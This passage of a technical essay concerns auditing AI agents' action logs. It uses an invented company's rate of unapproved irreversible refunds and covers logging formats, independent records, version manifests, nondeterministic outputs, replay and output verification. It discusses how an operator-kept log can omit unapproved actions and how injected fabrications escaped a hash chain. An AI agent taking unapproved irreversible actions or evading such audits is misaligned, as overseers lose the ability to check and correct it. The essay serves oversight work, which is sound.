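The harness should also write a shorter entry before it sends the request. Otherwise, if it crashed between the request and the answer, the refund could go through without leaving a trace in its log. For an approved action, "approval_id" would point to a record in the approval service that contains the approver's account, the time and the scope. The harness stores only the pointer because it did not take part in the approval.

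The labels "irreversible" and "not_requested" each come with a rule. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a record that calls something "verified" should also identify who validated it, on what evidence, and how separate the validator was from the actor. The same applies to any label that someone will later count.

### Two published formats

A company that adopts a published logging format should first check it against the eight conditions.

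OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the fields for spans, which are records of single timed operations. The conventions are still in development. For a span that describes a call to an agent, they require only two fields in every case, the operation name and the model provider's name. They also require the agent's version and a conversation identifier when these are available. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. An auditor couldn't recompute the 0.40% from the fields recorded by default.

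*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format meant for audits. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and not a standard. This version expires in February 2027. It gives August 2026 as the date the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems take effect, but, as Zhao notes, an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The draft makes twelve fields mandatory. Nine record the record's identifier and time, the agent's identifier and version, the session, the action's type, details and outcome, and how far others have verified the agent's identity. Two more link the record to the previous one by storing that earlier record's identifier and hash. The last field, the phase, shows whether the component wrote the record before, during or after the action.

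| Needed for the 0.40% | OpenTelemetry agent spans | *Agent Audit Trail* draft |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Conversation identifier, when available | Session identifier, mandatory |
| Tool arguments | Only inside opt-in messages | Hash only |
| Outcome | Error type, if the operation failed | Mandatory, with five possible values |
| Approval | No dedicated field | No dedicated field, but a "decision" record can express it |
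| Approval before action | No dedicated field | Phase of the record, mandatory |
| Who wrote the record | No dedicated field | Mandatory if it was not the agent |

The phase field is the draft's best idea for this purpose. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record of the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, and a second record of the result, so an auditor can see that the decision came first. In the first record, "success" means that the agent may proceed, while in the second it means that the action worked. A query that counts every "success" would therefore count a successful action twice.

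Counting sessions can also mislead an auditor. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, the draft gives each path its own session. If 50,000 of the March runs each produced one additional session this way, the archive would hold 550,000 sessions, and an auditor who counted sessions as runs would calculate a rate of 0.36%.

Audit records often omit an action's arguments. Zhao finds this gap in a draft on agent identity from an IETF working group, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not values such as the recipient. Permissions are often missing too. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that existing approaches mostly record the structure and operations of a run, and only some add reasoning or permissions.

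### Who should write each field

An agent's statement that it has issued a refund is only a claim. The harness has direct evidence of the request it sent, and the payment system has direct evidence of the payment. Each component should record its own actions and refer to the other components' records for the rest.

Zhao proves that one party's records are never enough to confirm a claim such as "a person approved every refund". If only the agent and its operators wrote the records, they could have left out an unapproved refund. The records would be identical whether or not that refund happened, but the claim would be false if it did, so no reliable rule could declare the claim supported from those records alone. Signatures and hashes don't change this. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A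 hash chain over that log flagged none of them, as the proof would lead one to expect, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log's result is weak evidence about how such logs would perform in other systems.

Who keeps the second log should depend on which error the auditor fears. Zhao accepts a mail gateway or an authorization server run by another team in the same firm, provided the agent's team can't alter its records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, assumes that an attacker may control all of the operator's infrastructure, and so trusts only the service that receives the agent's call. Sharif recommends an independent gateway or monitoring process, arguing that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That argument is less convincing when the company that publishes the figure also owns the gateway. A gateway run by another team would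 catch most bugs in the harness, but if the company itself might want a lower rate, the auditor needs records from outside the company, such as a bank's.

In Figuera's scheme, the receiving service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the time, the type of action, the result status, and hashes of the input and output. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never calls a service generates no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

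Most companies can get much of the benefit by matching two ordinary logs. The harness generates an identifier for each action ("act-90b7" in the example) and sends it with the request. The payment system stores the identifier with the payment. At the end of the month, someone joins the two logs on that identifier and looks for entries that appear in only one of them.

Suppose the auditor does this for all the irreversible actions of March and finds the following:

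| Found in | Actions | Effect on the 2,000 unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 7,940 | None |
| Harness log only | 60, all unapproved | Subtract 60 |
| Receiving systems' logs only | 140 | Add between 0 and 140 |

The 60 were requests that a receiving system accepted into a queue and later rejected, so nothing happened. The 140 are harder to explain because, as with the fourth email in Zhao's example, they may not all be the agent's. If none of the 140 were the agent's, the count falls to 1,940 and the rate to 0.39%. If all 140 were unapproved actions by the agent, each in a separate run with no other unapproved action, the count rises to 2,080 and the rate to 0.42%. Giving the agent an account that no person can use would have narrowed this range considerably.

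Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match records by time and amount, and can't distinguish two €20 refunds made in the same minute. Even with a shared identifier, the records can still differ for harmless reasons, such as when the harness requests a refund just before midnight on 31 March and the payment system executes it in April.

Some actions, such as editing a file on the agent's own machine, have no outside receiver. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes three interceptors for such actions. One is placed between the agent and its tool servers, one intercepts shell commands, and one monitors the file system. After the session, a separate process compares their records with the agent's own account and writes a score for how well the two agree.

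Independent recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a layer that checks and records each tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a run with 20 tool calls would take about a sixth of a second longer. Aegis can also block calls, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless ones, a problem that a layer which only records would avoid. For most companies, the larger burden is probably organisational, because other teams and suppliers have to store an identifier they don't need, and someone has to investigate the mismatches.

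Several companies may share this work. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, and should let users inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer, which puts the agent to work, should adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the logs and use them to detect incidents. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the program that passes tasks between them) should keep their records consistent across companies. The deployer can't switch on a field the developer never built, so it should put the eight conditions in the purchase contract.

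### Full content or metadata

Ezell and colleagues want companies to store complete inputs and outputs by default. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and allows only hashes of them. But the draft lets a company choose to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile.

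| What the company keeps | A question it can still answer | A question it can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only (tool, time, outcome, approval) | Did an approval come before each refund? | Did the approval cover this amount? |
| Metadata and hashes of the arguments | Is this attachment the one the agent sent? | What did the agent send, if nobody kept a copy? |
| Metadata, arguments and results | How many actions are irreversible under a new rule? | Did a hidden instruction in an email cause the action? |
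| The full transcript as well | What had the agent read before it acted? | What happened outside the run? |

Storage cost is rarely the main reason to record less. If each March run produced 20 event records of one kilobyte, the whole month would take up 10 gigabytes. Full transcripts of two megabytes each would take up a terabyte, which costs a few tens of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Secrecy and privacy are better reasons. Transcripts collect customers' letters, confidential prompts and sometimes passwords in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can find them. Hashes protect less than Sharif suggests, since anyone can hash every plausible refund amount and compare the results with the recorded hash.

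A company can reduce the risk by limiting who sees what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes separate views of the same record. An auditor sees policy versions, the scope of credentials and any overrides, while a person affected by an action sees only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy.

For the March figure, a reasonable compromise is to keep metadata, arguments and results for all 500,000 runs, and full transcripts for the 8,000 runs with an irreversible action and a random sample of the other 492,000. Without that sample, an auditor could read transcripts only for runs that the company's own classifier had flagged, and would have much less chance of finding what it missed. Suppose the company samples 1%, or 4,920 runs, and the auditor finds five in which the agent took an unapproved irreversible action that the classifier missed. That suggests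 about 500 such runs in the whole month, which would raise the rate to 0.50%. Because this estimate is based on only five runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43% to 0.63%, but even the low end is above the published figure.

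## Recording the versions of model, prompts, tools and data

The record of the €84.50 refund identifies the agent's model, prompts and tools only by the entry "man-0311", which points to a manifest of their exact versions. Logging the model's name would be simpler but less reliable, because the model can change while its name stays the same.

### Names that move

Some model names are aliases that a provider points to a newer model from time to time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so log entries with this name from September through November cover at least three versions. Google emails developers two weeks before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names, but by the time of an audit, the only remaining copy of that email may be in a former engineer's inbox.

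Other names refer to a snapshot, a version for which the provider has frozen the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). An auditor can't always tell from the name whether it refers to a snapshot or is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model.

Anthropic keeps the weights of a model snapshot constant but may change the software that serves the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities). The company says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

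Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the company's serving systems that degraded answers for weeks in August 2025. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change later raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could exclude the most probable next word, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. A customer's logs would have shown no change if they recorded only model names.

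The routing error also varied by host. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company should therefore log the host and time of every model call, so an auditor can compare the calls with any incident dates the provider publishes.

A similar change happened on 13 March 2026, in the middle of the invented company's month, when OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images but kept the model's name. If the company's agents used GPT-5.4 to inspect customers' photos of damaged goods, the runs on 12 March and 14 March used slightly different systems.

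### How often models change unannounced

Providers announce only some of these changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words and looked for lasting shifts. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in any month.

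Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no way to confirm the changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a company could run it alongside its agents and keep the results. But it needs a model that returns probabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't do.

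OpenAI has also supplied its own label, "system_fingerprint", which represents the backend configuration, according to Microsoft's *reproducible output* page. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these labels from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

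Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the model names, including dated snapshots, refers to a stable configuration. That may be true, but it's weak evidence about behaviour, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the label covers and a new value might only reflect a different machine. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in one of the six model names, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", between June and December 2025. OpenAI has since deprecated the label and omits it from its newer interface, so companies can't rely on it.

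The March count of 2,000 doesn't depend on the versions, because the refunds happened whichever model issued them. But someone who wants to know which system had a rate of 0.40% needs the versions. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if someone can later recover the configuration it describes, and "unbound" otherwise.

### The manifest of a run

| Field | What to store | A change it would reveal |
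|---|---|---|
| Model | The name requested, the name returned and the host | An alias that moved to a new snapshot |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the word choice is), output limit and reasoning effort, including defaults | A new default effort |
| System prompt | Hash of the full text | One added line |
| Harness | Commit identifier and a list of exact library versions | A bug in how the harness trims old messages |
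| Tool definitions | Hash of the names, descriptions and parameters | A renamed tool |
| Permissions | Hash of the access rights and approval rules | A higher limit for refunds without approval |
| Memory | Hash of the notes carried over from earlier runs | A mistaken note about a customer |
| Retrieved documents | Hash of each passage the model received | A revised refund policy |
| Classifiers in force | Name, version and threshold of each filter | A stricter filter that stops more runs |

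Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes to default effort, the harness and the system prompt in spring 2026. It covers the company's coding agent and a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of messages, which lowered scores by 3% in one evaluation. Anthropic found that the underlying model service was unaffected throughout.

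The manifest should list even the settings that nobody chose, such as the default effort. If an engineer never set the effort, the company's own code would look the same before and after 4 March. The manifest should also record when a model doesn't support a setting, as with custom temperature on GPT-6 Astra, because a blank could also mean that someone forgot to record it.

A hash of the weights would identify the model better than any name. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists a weight hash as a typical identifier for a model and a hash of the system prompt as a typical identifier for an agent. Only a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can compute the weight hash. A company that rents a model has to rely on the provider's names because, as Ristea and Mavroudis observe, commercial services don't yet have the infrastructure to prove cryptographically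 which model answered.

The harness is easier to identify because programmers usually keep its code in Git, a version control system that identifies each saved state, or commit, by a hash of its content. The manifest should give the commit hash because the label "harness/5.8" in the refund record could later refer to different code. Git branches move as programmers add code, and anyone with access can move or delete a tag.

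A lockfile lists the exact versions of the libraries that the harness uses, but the company should also keep copies of those libraries. In 2016, thousands of programs broke when left-pad, a small package they depended on, was removed from a public registry.

Even then, someone has to show that the program running in March came from that commit. Software engineers use signed build records for this. With in-toto, an open framework, whoever carries out a build step signs a statement containing hashes of the input and output files. SLSA, a related specification, grades builds by how hard such a record would be to forge. Neither covers a prompt that the harness loads from elsewhere after it starts.

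Providers' own classifiers are the hardest field to fill. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review, but the customer can't inspect the monitor. The company can at least record that the provider ended the run, and that run still counts towards the 500,000.

Most of these fields stay the same across thousands of runs, so those runs can share a manifest. Memory and retrieved documents differ from run to run and can change between steps, so the harness should put their hashes in the run's event records. Other fields can also change during a run, so every event record in the example has its own "manifest_id". Since October 2026, companies that use OpenAI's hosted agents have been able to replace the whole tool list during a session. The published metric needs a separate manifest for its query and definitions.

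### Storing each item once

Content addressing stores each item once, under its own hash, and puts only the hash in the records. If all 500,000 runs used the company's 20-kilobyte system prompt, the prompt would be stored once instead of 500,000 times.

- With a full copy for every run, the prompts take up 20 kilobytes × 500,000 = 10 gigabytes.
- With content addressing, one copy takes up 20 kilobytes and the hashes take up 32 bytes × 500,000 = 16 megabytes.

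That is about 600 times less, and shared manifests would reduce it further. The hash also lets an auditor check the stored prompt in 2027.

The saving disappears if the harness inserts the customer's name or today's date into the prompt, because every run then has a different text and hash. Engineers can avoid this by storing the fixed and variable parts separately. Each record then lists the parts in order, with a hash of the finished text, so the auditor can reassemble the prompt and confirm that it matches.

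Content addressing also makes deletion more dangerous. If someone deletes the only stored copy of the prompt, 500,000 records will reference a missing prompt, and nobody can recover the text from its hash.

### A run as a provenance graph

A manifest lists what went into a run but doesn't show which input led to which action. *PROV-DM* (2013), a W3C standard, provides a vocabulary for describing those links, with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a prompt. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, a company or a piece of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

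In these terms, the refund in run-184422 looks like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | used | Customer's message, system prompt, tool definitions |
| Refund request | was generated by | Model call |
| Tool call act-90b7 | used | Refund request |
| Refund pay-661204 | was generated by | Tool call act-90b7 |
| Tool call act-90b7 | was associated with | The AI agent |
| The AI agent | acted on behalf of | user-58210 |

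An auditor can trace a refund back to the prompt and the message that led to it, or start from the prompt and find every refund that followed from it.

The format can't guarantee that any of these statements is true. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid. That suits an audit in which the harness's records conflict with the payment system's, but the auditor still has to decide which to believe.

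*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents by adding types for the agent, its tools, each model call, the prompt and the response. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and an AI agent chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The graph lets an engineer trace a strange choice back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor readings, and forward to the layers it affected.

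Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Their software records the model's name and settings but not yet the versions of the model and tools. In their code example the model is "gpt-4o", an alias, so an auditor could trace a decision to that name and still not know which snapshot made it.

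The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that logs give the order of events, but analyzing dependencies requires a graph. *LEDGER* (2026) proposes building the graph after the run so that a human reviewer can trace an agent's claims to the evidence behind them. Ordinary records with shared identifiers are enough for a count like the March figure. They are also enough to build a graph later, if the engineers recorded the identifiers and hashes at the time.

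### Where the versions get lost

A company can keep every log and still lose the versions, usually because a record points to something that someone later changes or deletes.

**Feature flags** turn a behaviour on for some users without a new release, so two runs of the same commit on the same day can behave differently. While Anthropic was investigating the forgetful coding agent, an unrelated internal experiment on its servers made the fault harder to reproduce. The harness should record the value of every flag at the start of each run.

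**Configuration held by a provider** can disappear. In June 2025, OpenAI let developers store a prompt on its platform and call it by an identifier. A year later it announced that it would end both stored prompts and Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 30 November 2026 as Agent Builder's shutdown date. A company that logged only the identifiers and didn't export the prompts could be unable to recover them.

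Web pages change without notice, so the harness has to save the text an agent reads as well as the address. If an agent read a courier's refund terms in March and the page had different terms by September 2027, an auditor with only the address couldn't tell what the agent had read.

**Tools run by third parties** change when their suppliers choose. An update to Google's hosted Antigravity agent renamed the tool "list_files" to "list_dir" and its parameter "path" to "DirectoryPath". A query that counted calls to the old name would find none made after the switch. A supplier can also change what a tool does without renaming it, so the company should log any version number the tool returns.

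Keeping configuration in an editable database is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the invented company kept its system prompt in a database that staff could edit through a web form. Around midday on 19 March, someone added a line telling the agent to offer a refund before store credit. Refunds under €100 needed no approval, so more refunds went out without it.

| | Runs | Unapproved irreversible actions | Rate |
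|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 300,000 | 600 | 0.20% |
| New prompt | 200,000 | 1,400 | 0.70% |
| All of March | 500,000 | 2,000 | 0.40% |

The published figure is still correct for March, but the agent's rate wasn't 0.40% under either prompt, and 0.70% is a better guide to April. With a hash of the prompt in each manifest, an auditor can produce this table in minutes. If the harness logged only the prompt's name, the auditor would find only the text in use in September 2027 in the database and could calculate only one rate. The hashes wouldn't prove that the new line caused the increase, since a faulty batch of goods that week could also have led to more refunds.

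## What running the agent again can and cannot show

An auditor who has every version on file might rerun the March agent with the same prompt and customer message to see whether it issues the €84.50 refund again. A different result would prove very little, because a model can answer identical inputs differently even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

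### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1004, rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

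Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up a language model's additions by dividing them among many small units, and how they divide them depends on how many requests the server is handling together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two units. If there is only one request, the units share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four, each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The order of addition affects rounding, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how busy the server was.

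A server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send. Varying answers are commonly attributed to parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication returns exactly the same result.

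Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the server used code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The hardware and the number of requests handled together can also change a model's answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, GPU count and the number of requests handled together. With the usual 16-bit numbers, over 90% of a small reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged between settings. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one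 setting, while in another "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of answers diverged, but the model needed twice the memory and time.

Such differences can affect single answers much more than averages. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model the same 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. On small tests, the average also varies. On a 30-question contest, the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' reasoning model had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the 12 settings.

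### What deterministic serving costs

In 2025, Thinking Machines' fixed-order code needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The slowdowns reported in 2026 depend heavily on the method. Xin and colleagues measured the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own method, which fixes only the choices that depend on server load, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase of about 1.8% on its own system. Mixing deterministic and ordinary requests can slow both kinds. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one deterministic request among eleven forced the whole group onto slower code and cut the server's output by 56%.

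A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers with fairly little overhead. But Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model, deployment and settings, so an auditor in September 2027 would also need the GPUs and software used in March 2026. A company that rents its model can get repeatable answers this way only if the provider offers the option.

### From one token to a whole run

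Small differences can grow over an agent's run, because a changed word can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call becomes part of the next prompt. If each step had a 1% chance of differing from the original, about 82% of 20-step runs would repeat exactly, but only about 13% of 200-step runs would.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on invented financial tasks. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each of 50 data-repair cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. The requests used the provider's default temperature, so random sampling probably caused part of the variation.

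In all three attempts at a case with a negative trade price, the agent decided to quarantine the record, but it called the tool for escalating to a person in only one. Someone auditing approvals has to look at that call, and would miss the difference by comparing only the final decisions.

The number of attempts also affects how consistent an agent looks. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three attempts will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. Any claim that an agent "repeated its behaviour" should include the number of attempts.

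### Retired models and real refunds

By September 2027 the provider may have retired the March model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats repeating a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. It doesn't guarantee that the recorder can reproduce the original answer. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes a later test possible, but the auditor still needs permission to run the model, and the provider needs software that can serve it.

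With an open-weight model, the company can keep its own copy, which should include the serving software and its settings. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Another host's model of the same name is a poor substitute because it may behave differently. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

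The agent's environment has changed too. The courier's web page has new terms, the customer's order is closed, and the payment system might reject the refund or pay it again. Simulated tools avoid a second payment, but they can rely on stored responses only while the agent makes the same requests as it did in March. Once it looks up a different order, someone has to decide what the simulation should return, and the rerun's result depends partly on that decision.

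### Replaying the harness

Replay avoids most of these problems by running only the harness again:

1. The auditor starts the March version of the harness with the run's original input.
2. When the harness builds a prompt, the replay program compares it with the stored prompt or its hash, then returns the stored model output.
3. When the harness issues a tool call, the program compares the call with the record and returns the stored result without executing anything.
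4. If anything differs, the program reports the first mismatch.

Temporal, a company whose software lets programs resume after a crash, uses the same principle. In an example from Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, a program draws the random number 84 and starts a timer. During replay, it draws 14 and requests a different operation instead of the timer, so the replay fails. The program should have recorded the random number.

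Replay tests the harness's work between model calls. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), that work includes shortening the history and managing memory.

| Part of the run | Does replay test it? |
|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt and shortening the history | Yes, if the company stored each prompt or its hash |
| Reading the tool call from the model's output | Yes |
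| Deciding whether an action needs approval | Yes, if the harness decides and its inputs are on record |
| Retrying and stopping | Yes, if the errors and times are on record |
| The model's choice of action | No, the stored output supplies it |
| What the tool did | No, the stored result supplies it |
| Whether a person really approved | No, the stored approval supplies it |

Replay with stored tool results doesn't test the approval check if it sits inside a tool, because the tool's code never runs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, made 192 small changes to the safety checks inside the tools of six simulated agents, and this kind of replay detected none of them. Running the tools live on the stored model output detected 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. An auditor who runs such tools live should do so in a sandbox, so that a faulty check can't cause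 a real payment.

Chawla and Koul's program checks how often each stored call occurs, but not the order of different calls. It could therefore accept a replay in which the approval came after the refund, so an auditor of the March figure also has to compare the order.

Replay also can't restore what the harness didn't record. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. A replay of that record would show no sign of this exchange. A hash of each prompt, recorded when it was sent, might expose the gap if the next prompt contained the rejection.

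Suppose the auditor of the March figure replays all 8,000 runs that included an irreversible action. In 7,950 of them, the harness makes the same decisions as before. In the other 50, it asks for approval of refunds that it sent without approval in March. These refunds were in pounds, and the harness had looked up the exchange rate without recording it. A refund of £85 was worth €98 in March and €101 in September 2027, which put it over the €100 limit.

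The published rate of unapproved actions stays at 0.40%, because all 2,000 actions happened without approval. If the auditor counted the replay's decisions instead, the number would wrongly fall to 1,950 and the rate to 0.39%. The replay shows that the log is missing a field.

The records also have to be well organized. In a test in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor could replay all 44 decisions of a financial agent when the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, but none when the same files were unarranged.

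### Did this model write this output?

Since replay takes the model's output as given, an auditor may want to check separately that the output came from the claimed model. Exact comparison would reject many genuine outputs because of rounding, so practical methods allow small differences.

**TOPLOC** (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) requires storing a fingerprint of the model's largest internal values every 32 tokens during the original run. These values are the least affected by rounding. The auditor later feeds the stored text through the same model and checks that the new values are close enough to the stored ones. In the paper's tests, the method accepted every genuine output, even on different GPUs, and rejected every output from a different model or an altered prompt. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. If every March run produced 10,000 tokens, the month's fingerprints would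 take up about 40 gigabytes.

A valid fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a dishonest provider could write any text, pass it through the real model and store valid fingerprints.

Token-DiFR needs only the stored tokens and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor works out which token a trusted copy of the model would have chosen at each position and measures how far the stored token falls short of it. In its developers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method used 300 tokens to distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly. It sometimes failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor's GPUs differed from the provider's.

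Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for testing each run separately. If all 500,000 March runs were genuine, 5,000 of them would still look suspicious. It makes more sense to pool tokens from many runs and test whether the provider served the right model in general.

Both methods need the weights, so only the provider can apply them to a closed model. Outsiders can ask the model the same question many times and compare the distribution of answers with a trusted reference, but this identifies only the model answering now, which may not be the one that answered in March. Cryptographic proofs could let an outsider check the computation without the weights, but they are still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 99 seconds to prove a single request to TinyLlama, a very small model.

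### When many new runs are worth the trouble

New runs are useful for questions about cause, such as whether the March rate rose from 0.20% to 0.70% because of the new line in the system prompt or because of a faulty batch of goods. The auditor can draw tasks at random from the March archive and run each one with and without the new line, using the March model and simulated tools. Both sets of runs use the same tasks, so the faulty goods can't explain a difference between them.

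The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs needed with each prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.007 × 0.993) / (0.007 − 0.002)² ≈ 2,800.

The auditor would expect about six unapproved actions with the old prompt and 20 with the new one. The formula is rough for counts this small, so somewhat more runs would be sensible. Distinguishing 0.40% from 0.35% would take about 235,000 runs in each group, which is rarely worth the money.

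The auditor should fix the tasks, the number of runs and the analysis in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adding runs until a difference looked significant. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a procedure for testing hosted models, requires this advance planning and also forbids deleting any response, however odd.

| Audit question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| How many unapproved irreversible actions happened in March? | Stored records only |
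| Did a person approve this refund before the payment? | Stored records only |
| Did the harness follow its own approval rule? | Stored records and replay |
| Could the claimed model have produced this output? | The stored output, the weights and a seed or fingerprint |
| Did the new line in the prompt raise the rate? | New runs with the March model and tasks |
| How does today's agent behave? | New runs |

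If the March model is gone, the auditor can still test the new line on the model's successor, but the result may not apply to March. The test also requires the March tasks, which no model can replace.

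## Gaps, sampling and the order of events

Even with the right fields and exact versions, the March archive can lack some events, contain others twice or list events in the wrong order. These faults are normal in a system that produces millions of records. How much they matter depends mostly on whether the missing records differ from the surviving ones.

Suppose a fault deletes every tenth run, regardless of what happened in it. The archive then holds 450,000 runs and 1,800 unapproved irreversible actions, and the rate is still 0.40%. Suppose instead that the harness logs an action only if the tool returns a response, and that 150 of the 2,000 unapproved actions took effect even though the call timed out. The auditor then counts 1,850 actions and gets a rate of 0.37%, so this fault distorts the rate more than the first, although it loses far fewer records.

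### How records go missing or double

Crashes destroy the newest records because a harness usually holds records in memory until it uploads them in a batch. The archive then lacks the last few seconds before the crash, which are often what an investigator most wants to see.

**Container resets** can erase log entries. Many agents work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. If the system returns the container to an earlier state, any log stored inside it loses the entries written since then. A refund sent during that period would be missing from the log, even though the reset doesn't reverse it.

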